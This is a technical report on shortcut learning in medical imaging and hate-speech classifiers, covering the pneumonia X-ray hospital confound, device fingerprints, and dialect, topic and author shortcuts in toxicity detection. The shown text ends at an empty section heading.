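# Documented failures of shortcut learning in medical imaging and hate-speech detection

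## What shortcut learning is and how it is detected

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answer by relying on a cue that merely accompanies what it should be judging. Such a model does well on data that resemble its training data but can fail on data from other sources. Many of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging and hate-speech detection.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Several did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Another network identified the hospital system an X-ray came from almost every time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, recognizing the hospital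 could help a network predict the disease.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers were up to twice as likely to mark tweets as offensive if they were in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The people who labelled the training tweets had also marked AAE tweets as offensive more often, so the dialect itself predicted the label.

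Other names for shortcut learning include spurious correlation, confounding and Clever Hans behaviour, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model relies on that correlation for its decisions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no generally accepted formal definition. In this report, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data from the training source but relies on a cue other than the intended signal, and can fail on data from elsewhere. The intended signal is what the model should judge by, such as lung disease in an X-ray or hostility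 in a message.

### Why a test on similar data can miss a shortcut

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, often millions, that turns an input into a score for each possible label. Its developers collect examples with known labels, such as X-rays with diagnoses from radiologists' reports or tweets labelled by paid annotators. During training, the model produces a score for an example, a loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This repeats many thousands of times. The procedure does not specify how the model should get from the input to the label, so the model can learn any method that lowers the error.

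Developers normally split their data at random, train the model on most of it, use a small part to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the rest for a final check. This check is called an internal test because the held-out data comes from the same sources as the training data. It is good at catching a model that has memorised its examples, but it can't expose a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same coincidences in both the training and test data. If most of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data came from one hospital, most of those in the test data did too, so a model that recognises the hospital can score as well as one that recognises pneumonia.

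An external test uses data from a hospital, platform or population that supplied no training data. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of brain-scan models for Alzheimer's disease, cites a 2025 count in which only seven of 44 studies (15.9%) reported an external test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of the problem, illustrates it with a toy experiment. The researchers generated 4,000 training pictures, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the picture, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to sort the training pictures with 100% accuracy and had no trouble with new pictures that kept the same layout. When the researchers placed the shapes anywhere in the picture,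 accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance. The network had learned where stars appear but little or nothing about what they look like.

Geirhos and colleagues place this result in a scheme of four nested sets of decision rules. The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. The second set holds the rules that work on the training data, some of which only memorise it and fail on new pictures of the same kind. The third holds the rules that also pass an internal test. These include judging by shape, by position, and by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The innermost set holds the intended rule, judging by shape, which still works when position and size change. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the internal test but are not the intended rule.

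A test can therefore expose a shortcut only if it breaks the coincidence behind it. Randomizing positions in the pictures exposes the position rule, but exposing the pixel-counting rule requires varying the size. So a model that has passed one external test may still rely on a shortcut whose cue was the same at the training and test sites.

A model's design also affects which shortcuts it learns. When the researchers trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture and so has difficulty using absolute position, it scored 100% on both the training pictures and the scrambled ones. But this design doesn't prevent a network from learning shortcuts that don't depend on position. The pneumonia networks were also convolutional, and a metal token looks the same wherever it appears.

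People decide what counts as "intended"; it is not a property of the data. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds and relies on the background. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to name the kind of bird, but if the task is to name the habitat, it is the intended signal and the bird is the shortcut. In medicine, shortcuts can be hard to distinguish from intended signals, because a patient's age or sex may legitimately bear on the diagnosis.

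### What a shortcut needs

A model can learn a shortcut only if it can detect the cue and the cue predicts the label in the training data.

The correlation may exist in the world, as with water birds and water, or it may come from how the data was collected. The second kind is common in medical datasets. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives the example of two scanner manufacturers whose images differ visibly, for instance in brightness. If most of the sick patients were scanned on one make, a model can easily get a perfect training score by telling the makes apart. Scanner type is an acquisition cue, a trace of how the image was made or stored. Other acquisition cues include contrast, patient position and the style of the laterality marker (the letter or metal token that shows left or right).

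An acquisition cue often arises from a confounder, a factor linked to both the label and the look of the data. The confounder is usually the hospital, whose mix of patients affects how many have the disease and whose equipment affects how the images look. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" loosely for the cue itself, but the 2024 survey recommends keeping the word for the common cause, and this report does so from here on. In the Alzheimer's count, 79.5% of the studies did not control for confounders at all.

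A model can learn a shortcut because it is easy to extract, even when another cue predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They varied the two separately in artificial data. One feature gave the correct label 90% of the time, and the researchers amplified a second, less reliable feature in the input. With enough amplification, the networks relied on the second feature more than an optimal classifier would. The effect also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better guide. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden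 layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

However, a model can meet both conditions without using a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined a skin model in which acne was strongly associated with youth. The model's internal representation contained the patient's age, and its performance differed by age, but varying how much age information it encoded did not systematically change the performance gap. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. Much of the argument over individual cases is about whether the model relies on a cue or only encodes it.

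### Overfitting, changed data and biased labels

Three other problems produce similar symptoms. Overfitting is the simplest to rule out, because an overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and so already fails the internal test. A model with a shortcut passes that test, often with an excellent score, but starts to fail on data from other sources.

An ordinary change in the data is harder to rule out. A model may use the right signal and still lose accuracy at a new site because the patients there are older, sicker, or have a form of the disease that was rare in its training data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models it covered did somewhat worse on outside data. One of them, a fracture classifier trained on younger patients, produced many more false positives in an older group, and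 the age difference can explain this without a shortcut. A drop in accuracy on outside data is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but by itself is weak evidence of one.

Label bias is systematic error in the labels that human annotators or automatic tools supply as ground truth. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) distinguishes it from changes in population or disease rates, which can leave the relation between the image and the correct label the same for everybody. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the recorded label means different things in different groups, and a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would be marked wrong on some test cases.

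Label bias and shortcuts can also reinforce each other. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) studied eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a patient trait such as age, sex or race. For each pairing, they relabelled a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all against the original labels. Where group membership was harder to predict from the images (an AUC below 0.9, on the measure explained next), the corrupted labels did no statistically significant harm. As group membership became easier to predict, the models did worse on the group with corrupted labels. Sex in chest X-rays was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.98 or above. Jones and Glocker argue that a model can learn a separate, faulty rule for a group only if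 it can identify who belongs to that group.

The tweets fit this pattern. Annotators' habits made the dialect correlate with the label, and a classifier can detect the dialect from the text. An external test might not reveal the problem, because if annotators with the same habits labeled the new tweets, the test would count the same mistakes as correct.

### AUC, false positive rate and calibration

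Most of the results in this literature are AUC values. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a model might score five X-rays, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that show pneumonia and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three that do not. There are six ways to pair an X-ray that shows pneumonia with one that does not, and the one with pneumonia scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore five sixths, or about 0.83.

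Now suppose that both pneumonia X-rays and one healthy one came from hospital A, and the other two healthy ones came from hospital B. A second model ignores the lungs and gives 0.8 to every X-ray from A and 0.1 to every X-ray from B. It scores the pneumonia X-ray higher in four of the six pairs and ties in the other two. A tie counts as half, so its AUC is also 0.83. At a third hospital, where all the X-rays carry the same hospital cue, the model gives them all the same score and its AUC falls to 0.5.

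The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a model wrongly flags, and it depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first model flags one of the three healthy patients, a rate of 33%. A toxicity classifier scores text for hate, abuse or offensiveness, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it marks as harmful. This rate can be far higher for one group of writers than for another, even when overall accuracy looks acceptable.

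Calibration is the match between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the disease. The first model's scores average 0.46 and two of the five patients (0.40) are ill, so its average prediction is fairly close. Dividing every score by 100 would leave their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model would then predict an average risk below 0.5% in a group where 40% are ill. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this point with a cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and add that no AUC value is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

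### Three meanings of "real-world"

Reports of shortcut learning often call a failure "real-world", which can mean three different things. The failure may occur in a research model trained on real data, such as the pneumonia networks, which used X-rays from real patients but in a simulated screening task. It may occur in a released product that outsiders have tested. Sap and colleagues did a small test of this kind when they entered harmless AAE phrases into Perspective, a public toxicity classifier from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, and got much higher scores than for the general American English equivalents. Their result describes how the product behaves on chosen inputs but doesn't show what any website did with the scores. Or the failure may occur in a system in use, where researchers observe the effects on actual patients or users. Only this third kind of evidence can show harm directly. This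 report states which of the three applies to each later case.

### Five kinds of evidence

External tests compare a model's performance on data from its original source and from elsewhere. They can show a drop in performance without showing its cause. Subgroup audits measure performance separately on parts of the test set, which can reveal differences hidden by the overall figure. Researchers can also alter the input, for instance by hiding a marker or rewording a sentence, and check whether the prediction changes. This gives more direct evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, but a reassuring result can mislead. For example, *Mask of Truth* masked parts of medical images, and the AUC gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma detection. In other studies, researchers test whether a model can detect information such as a patient's race from a scan,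 and then whether it uses that information. Researchers also observe systems in use, where they have the least control over the conditions and the outcomes matter most.

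## Pneumonia classifiers tested at other hospitals

As far as Zech and colleagues knew in 2018, nobody had tested whether a network trained to read X-rays also worked at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient care network. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

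The researchers rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia classifier whose developers had reported its performance on NIH images. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back about a fifth of the images from each of these hospitals for testing (22,062 from NIH and 8,388 from Mount Sinai), with no patient in both the training and test data. They used Indiana images only for testing. No patient's care depended on these research models. Their AUCs were as follows.

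| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external scores five times, and the external score was significantly lower in three of the comparisons. The NIH model did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model did worse at NIH, and the pooled model, trained on data from both, scored 0.931 on its own hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana.

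The bottom row looks odd because the pooled model scored higher on the two hospitals' images together (0.931) than on the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) or the NIH images alone (0.733). An average of the two separate scores would fall between them.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The extra points come from telling the hospitals apart. A rule could score patients by hospital alone, ranking those from Mount Sinai above those from NIH. Its true positive rate (TPR) would be the share of pneumonia patients who come from Mount Sinai, and its false positive rate (FPR) would be the share of patients without pneumonia who do.

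Now pick one patient with pneumonia and one without. The rule ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). If both are from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half. Adding these up gives:

AUC = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

At a pneumonia rate of 34.2%, the 8,388 Mount Sinai test images include about 2,870 with pneumonia and 5,520 without. At 1.2%, the 22,062 NIH images include about 265 with pneumonia and 21,800 without. Labeling every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative therefore gives a true positive rate of 0.916 and a false positive rate of 0.202, for an AUC of (1 + 0.916 − 0.202) / 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861, mainly because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the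 whole collection. Their accuracy figures imply a rate of about 35.7% in the test images, which raises the calculated AUC to 0.860.

So a model could score 0.86 on this test without using any information about the lungs. The researchers added the hospital-only rule, the most useful baseline in the paper, after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

It also accounts for the pooled model's AUC of 0.931. If every patient with pneumonia in the pooled test data is paired with every patient without it, nearly three quarters of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of those correctly just by recognising the hospital. About a quarter of the pairs come from within one hospital. Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital exactly as well as the pooled model did.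 With each kind of pair weighted by how common it is, that model's AUC would be 0.737 + (0.182 × 0.805) + (0.065 × 0.733) = 0.931, the same as the pooled model's.

This agreement doesn't prove that the pooled model sorted by hospital. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and a model that used only the lungs might also have scored them higher. The single-hospital models give some idea of how much this matters, because they could not have learned that one hospital had more pneumonia than the other. Their published AUCs imply that the NIH model still ranked about 79% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, and the Mount Sinai model about 89%. The figure for the pooled model is about 98%.

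With a cut-off that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled model wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test. With the cut-off reset to catch 95% of cases at each hospital, it wrongly flagged 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at NIH. The pooled figure understates the false-alarm rate doctors would face, because they see only their own hospital's patients.

### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

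To test whether a network would exploit a difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports the results for all five sets. The second column below shows the result of the formula above for each set.

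| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict disease, the network performed equally well on the internal test and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of disease, the network's performance improved on the internal test and worsened in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original comparisons because the hospitals, the number of images and the overall rate of disease stayed the same.

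The experiment has two weaknesses. The significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score but don't compare the Indiana scores with one another, and the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). Skewing the rates also meant that 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the most extreme sets came from one hospital, so the network was trained on a narrower range of pneumonia, which could also have lowered its Indiana score. Neither weakness explains why the internal scores rose.

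### How a network can tell where an X-ray came from

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images.

Another network learned to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used at a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut. When the researchers later looked through the images, they found that the network could tell the departments apart because they used different machines, Konica Minolta on the wards and Fujifilm in the emergency department. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared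 white, and these images also carried distinctive text.

Retellings of the study often reduce its findings to the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) write that the pneumonia system "had unexpectedly learned to identify metal tokens". *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) presents "hospital tokens" as typical examples of shortcut learning. But the heatmaps that highlight the token came from the network trained to identify the hospital, and the study did not test whether removing the token changed a pneumonia score.

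The token wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital either. For 100 NIH images, the researchers examined the network's output over a grid of 49 regions. On average, the network assigned 35.7 regions per image to NIH with at least 95% certainty, and never fewer than 21. The corners were especially informative, but so was much of the rest of the image. The count may exaggerate how widely the clues were spread, since each region's output in a deep convolutional network also draws on surrounding pixels. Even so, covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because differences in exposure, processing and file compression can affect a whole image.

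### Other explanations for the lower scores

The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is good evidence that a network will predict pneumonia from the hospital where an image was taken when the two are correlated. The scores from other hospitals are, by themselves, weaker evidence than they first appear.

The pooled model scored highest of the three in Indiana, at 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725. It also ranked patients there better than it did within either of the hospitals whose data it was trained on, slightly better than at Mount Sinai and clearly better than at NIH. Its apparent drop from 0.931 therefore reflects an inflated starting figure. Training on data from a second hospital may well have helped, although the three models' confidence intervals overlap.

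The hospital shortcut cannot explain the losses of the single-hospital models, because each was trained on images from only one hospital. Part of the explanation is that the NIH test was harder for every model. The Mount Sinai model's score fell by 0.085 at NIH, but the model trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so training elsewhere accounts for at most about 0.033 of the drop. The gap was larger at Mount Sinai, where the NIH model's score fell by only 0.055 but was 0.107 below that of the model trained there.

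The criteria for labelling an image as pneumonia also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a program read the radiologists' reports and marked an image positive whenever the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. On 122 hand-labelled reports, it identified 34 of 41 pneumonia cases and wrongly marked seven of the other 81 as positive. A different program with stricter rules labelled the NIH images, and human curators labelled Indiana's. The patients differed too, as most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues name the lack of detail about the patients as their study's main limitation.

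Finally, Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the pooled model's interval there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The two single-hospital models' performance could also have dropped in Indiana by an amount the test was too small to detect.

### Chest X-ray tests from 2020 to 2026

If networks rely on acquisition cues, training them not to use one should improve their performance at other hospitals. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) tested this with view position, which is whether the beam passes through the patient from front to back or back to front. Very ill patients usually get the front-to-back view, so the view can help predict the diagnosis. A pneumonia classifier trained not to depend on the view did better on images from other hospitals than a standard classifier.

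Adding training data from other hospitals is a less dependable remedy. *When More is Less* (2023) combined four public chest X-ray collections in pairs and trained models for nine labels. In 43% of the settings, training on two hospitals instead of just one of them lowered the model's accuracy on its worst-served group, even though the test covered both hospitals. Balancing the data so that the hospital no longer predicted the label helped only in some cases.

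In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested every network on all four, the largest set of cross-hospital tests described here. The collections were ChestX-ray14 (NIH), CheXpert (Stanford Hospital), MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital) and PadChest (Spain). The researchers kept only back-to-front views so that view position could not reveal an image's source, but a separate network still identified the source almost perfectly.

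Scores usually fell sharply when networks were tested on images from a collection they weren't trained on. DenseNet-161, for example, scored 0.944 when trained and tested on PadChest, but 0.814 on the NIH images, 0.646 on Stanford's and 0.578 on Boston's. Network design affected scores less than the pairing of training and test collections. Even so, similar networks sometimes scored very differently on outside images. Two versions of ResNet trained on Stanford images did about equally well on Stanford's test images (0.828 and 0.816), but on PadChest one scored 0.590 and the other 0.880. A hospital in Spain could not have used the internal test results to choose between them.

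A later study got very different results for networks trained on NIH images and tested at Stanford. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Across the findings that the collections shared, the better network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. In the grid of Rafferty and colleagues, all seven NIH-trained networks scored between 0.484 and 0.538 on Stanford images, which is roughly chance level.

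Labels are one likely reason. Panels of three or five radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images that Chapagai and colleagues used. Rafferty and colleagues used labels that software had extracted from reports, and when they showed 120 of the Stanford images to two radiologists, each agreed with only about half of the labels. Yet networks trained at Stanford scored up to 0.848 against labels of the same kind, so the labels carried some information. A network that has learned anything about lungs should also do better than chance at another hospital. Scores this low suggest that something else differed as well, perhaps the way the researchers prepared the images, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

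Other recent tests also show that large losses are not inevitable. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system that had an average AUC of 0.994 on data from its home institution and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across the country. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare chest findings, every method did better on the outside NIH images than on the internal Spanish ones. The organisers warn that this does not prove that models now generalise. They screened the NIH cases to include more of the relevant findings and had radiologists confirm them, the test set was small, and the competition's measure of precision depends on how common each finding is.

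A model can also keep a good AUC at a new hospital when its cut-off no longer works there. Chapagai and colleagues chose their cut-offs on NIH data and left them unchanged. One of their networks caught 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8%, or one case in 121, at Stanford, although it still ranked edema patients well there, with an AUC of 0.83. The networks of Rafferty and colleagues mostly erred in the opposite direction and flagged nearly everybody. One trained at NIH cleared only 0.1% of the negative cases in Boston. The Thai system's sensitivity for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) fell to 66.9% at the 13 hospitals, though this figure is based on just 118 positive cases. Zech and colleagues had already found that predicted risks were badly miscalibrated between Mount Sinai and NIH. A hospital that adopts a model therefore has to reset its cut-offs on local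 patients, even if the model still ranks patients well.

Heatmaps are a poor substitute for such checks. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct findings from false alarms. Heatmaps for false alarms usually looked as anatomically sensible as those for correct findings. Adding the measure to the model's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 AUC. For one network, chest-centred heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

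Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked instead for traces of how an image was acquired that people might not see. They trained classifiers on Stanford images and grouped test images by frequency profile, roughly the balance between broad shading and fine detail. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, in some cases nearly twice as much. Within individual outside datasets, some groups also had unusually poor results that visible or demographic differences alone did not readily explain. These findings link errors to an image's frequency profile, but they don't establish that the classifiers used it as a shortcut.

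### Hardware signatures in photoacoustic imaging

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four photoacoustic imaging devices of the same commercial model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. Each device left its own traces, such as streaks from broken sensors, ring-shaped noise and differences in laser energy.

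They then took calf images from two of the devices, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. After a five-step correction that removed most of the visible traces, a network still identified the device with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 on patches measuring 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. Because the researchers cut these patches out before showing them to the network, the result is stronger evidence that the traces are widespread than the grid of 49 regions in the pneumonia study.

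The main experiment resembles the one with altered pneumonia rates. The researchers varied the correlation between device and disease from none (0) to complete (1 or −1) in both the training data and the test data. A classifier trained at −0.5 did well only when the test data kept or strengthened that correlation, and its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. Bias was already measurable at a training correlation of 0.25. With complete correlation, the classifier's predictions depended only on the device.

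A classifier trained on balanced data performed about equally well on both machines. Its early layers still contained much information about the machine, so here too a network could encode a cue without relying on it. Balancing required discarding images from an already small collection. The machines were also slightly different versions of the same model, so some of the traces may come from the version rather than the individual machine. But the disease was hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77) while the machine was trivially easy to identify, and this is when a shortcut can help a network most.

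### What an external test can and cannot show

An external test can show that an internal score was too optimistic for a particular hospital. To find out why, researchers need to compare models on the same test images, for example by training one at that hospital or by changing the training data in a controlled way, as in the pneumonia and photoacoustic studies. When a test set mixes hospitals, a score like 0.931 can be mistaken for diagnostic skill, so researchers also need a separate score for each hospital and the score they would get by predicting the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

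A good external score can also be misleading. Zech and colleagues point out that cleaner labels or clearer cases can make an outside test easier than the internal one. They also give examples of shortcuts that would work at other hospitals. A network might detect the chest drain that treats a collapsed lung instead of the collapse, or assign a higher risk of pneumonia to any X-ray from a portable scanner. Many hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a network that relies on this shortcut could score well at many outside hospitals.

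## Hate-speech classifiers tested on other datasets and platforms

Hospitals produce chest X-rays while treating patients, but researchers have to search for examples of hate speech because it is rare. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, 15,000 random tweets would include about 105 hateful ones, too few to train most classifiers. Searching for posts that are likely to be hateful gives researchers more examples, but it can also create shortcuts.

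### How researchers collect hateful posts

Researchers most often collect posts for hate-speech datasets by searching for keywords or following users who seem hateful, according to a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. For one of the most widely used datasets, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities and retrieved about 136,000 tweets. They labelled 16,914 of these as racist, sexist or neither, according to *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018). *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes another dataset of 20,360 tweets, collected using only ten keywords and phrases. The dataset of Founta and colleagues (2018) is closer to a random sample. They drew tweets from Twitter's live stream,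 but included extra ones with negative sentiment or offensive words.

Each collection method introduces its own cues. A keyword search can make a topic correlate with the label, and collecting posts from known offenders can do the same for an author's style. Searching for slurs also affects which dialects appear in the data, as a later section explains.

Most of the studies below report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, such as hateful and harmless. Unlike AUC, it has no fixed value for guessing, because it depends on how common each class is.

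### Football as a sign of sexism

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple text classifier on each of six datasets. They expected low scores on datasets where few abusive posts contained an openly abusive word, because sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to learn than insults. Five datasets fitted this pattern, but on the Waseem–Hovy dataset the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 in an internal test, even though only 44.4% of the abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive terms.

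This happened because many of the tweets were about women as football commentators, and many of those tweets were sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta dataset, which also came from Twitter, the top ten such words were all insults, swearwords or slurs.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football and sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the new tweets came from the same platform but sport was not associated with abuse in them. The gap is also too large to attribute to differences of opinion about what counts as abuse.

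In a second experiment, the researchers removed 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing. Macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747, while removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.763. Both drops were modest, but the researchers had looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so other misleading words remained in the data, as did the authors' writing styles.

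### Two authors who wrote most of the hateful tweets

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two neural classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on the Waseem–Hovy tweets. They reproduced both scores and found that an error had inflated each one. One team had used the test tweets when training the part of the model that turns words into numbers. The other had made extra copies of the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Correcting these errors lowered macro-F1 to 0.731 and 0.796. The drops came from testing errors rather than shortcuts, since a correctly run test on the same dataset would have given the lower scores.

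The authorship problem remains even in a proper internal test. Of the tweets that Arango and colleagues could still download, one user had written 44% of the sexist ones and another had written 96% of the racist ones. A simple rule could label everything by the first user sexist, everything by the second racist, and everything else harmless. In 1,000 tweets with the dataset's proportions, about 200 are sexist and 120 racist. The rule would catch 88 of the sexist tweets and 115 of the racist ones, and label 883 of the 1,000 correctly. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 0.87, although averaging the three classes' scores gives about 0.84. Like the hospital-only rule in the pneumonia study, it scores well without using the intended signal.

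The researchers tested whether the classifiers depended on authorship by splitting the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1, averaged over three such splits, was only 0.439 for one classifier and 0.349 for the other.

These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from a task with three classes instead of two. The published precision and recall also imply that about 53% of the test tweets were hateful, against roughly a third in the full dataset, and this alone would change F1. Recall is a better guide because it does not depend on the proportion of hateful tweets. The classifiers caught 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets by new authors, compared with between 48% and 81% of the tweets in each hateful class on the corrected internal test. The models relied on something specific to the authors they had seen, but authors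 differ in both style and favourite topics, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The attempted fix is less convincing. Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class, added hateful tweets from another dataset, and tested the retrained classifiers on a third dataset, from the SemEval 2019 competition. F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one classifier and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. But 42% of the SemEval tweets were hateful, so flagging every tweet would score 0.59. The added tweets may also have helped because they resembled the test data. Yin and Zubiaga cite a comparison in which the "hate speech" class in the added tweets' dataset was relatively close to SemEval's.

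### Training on one dataset and testing on another

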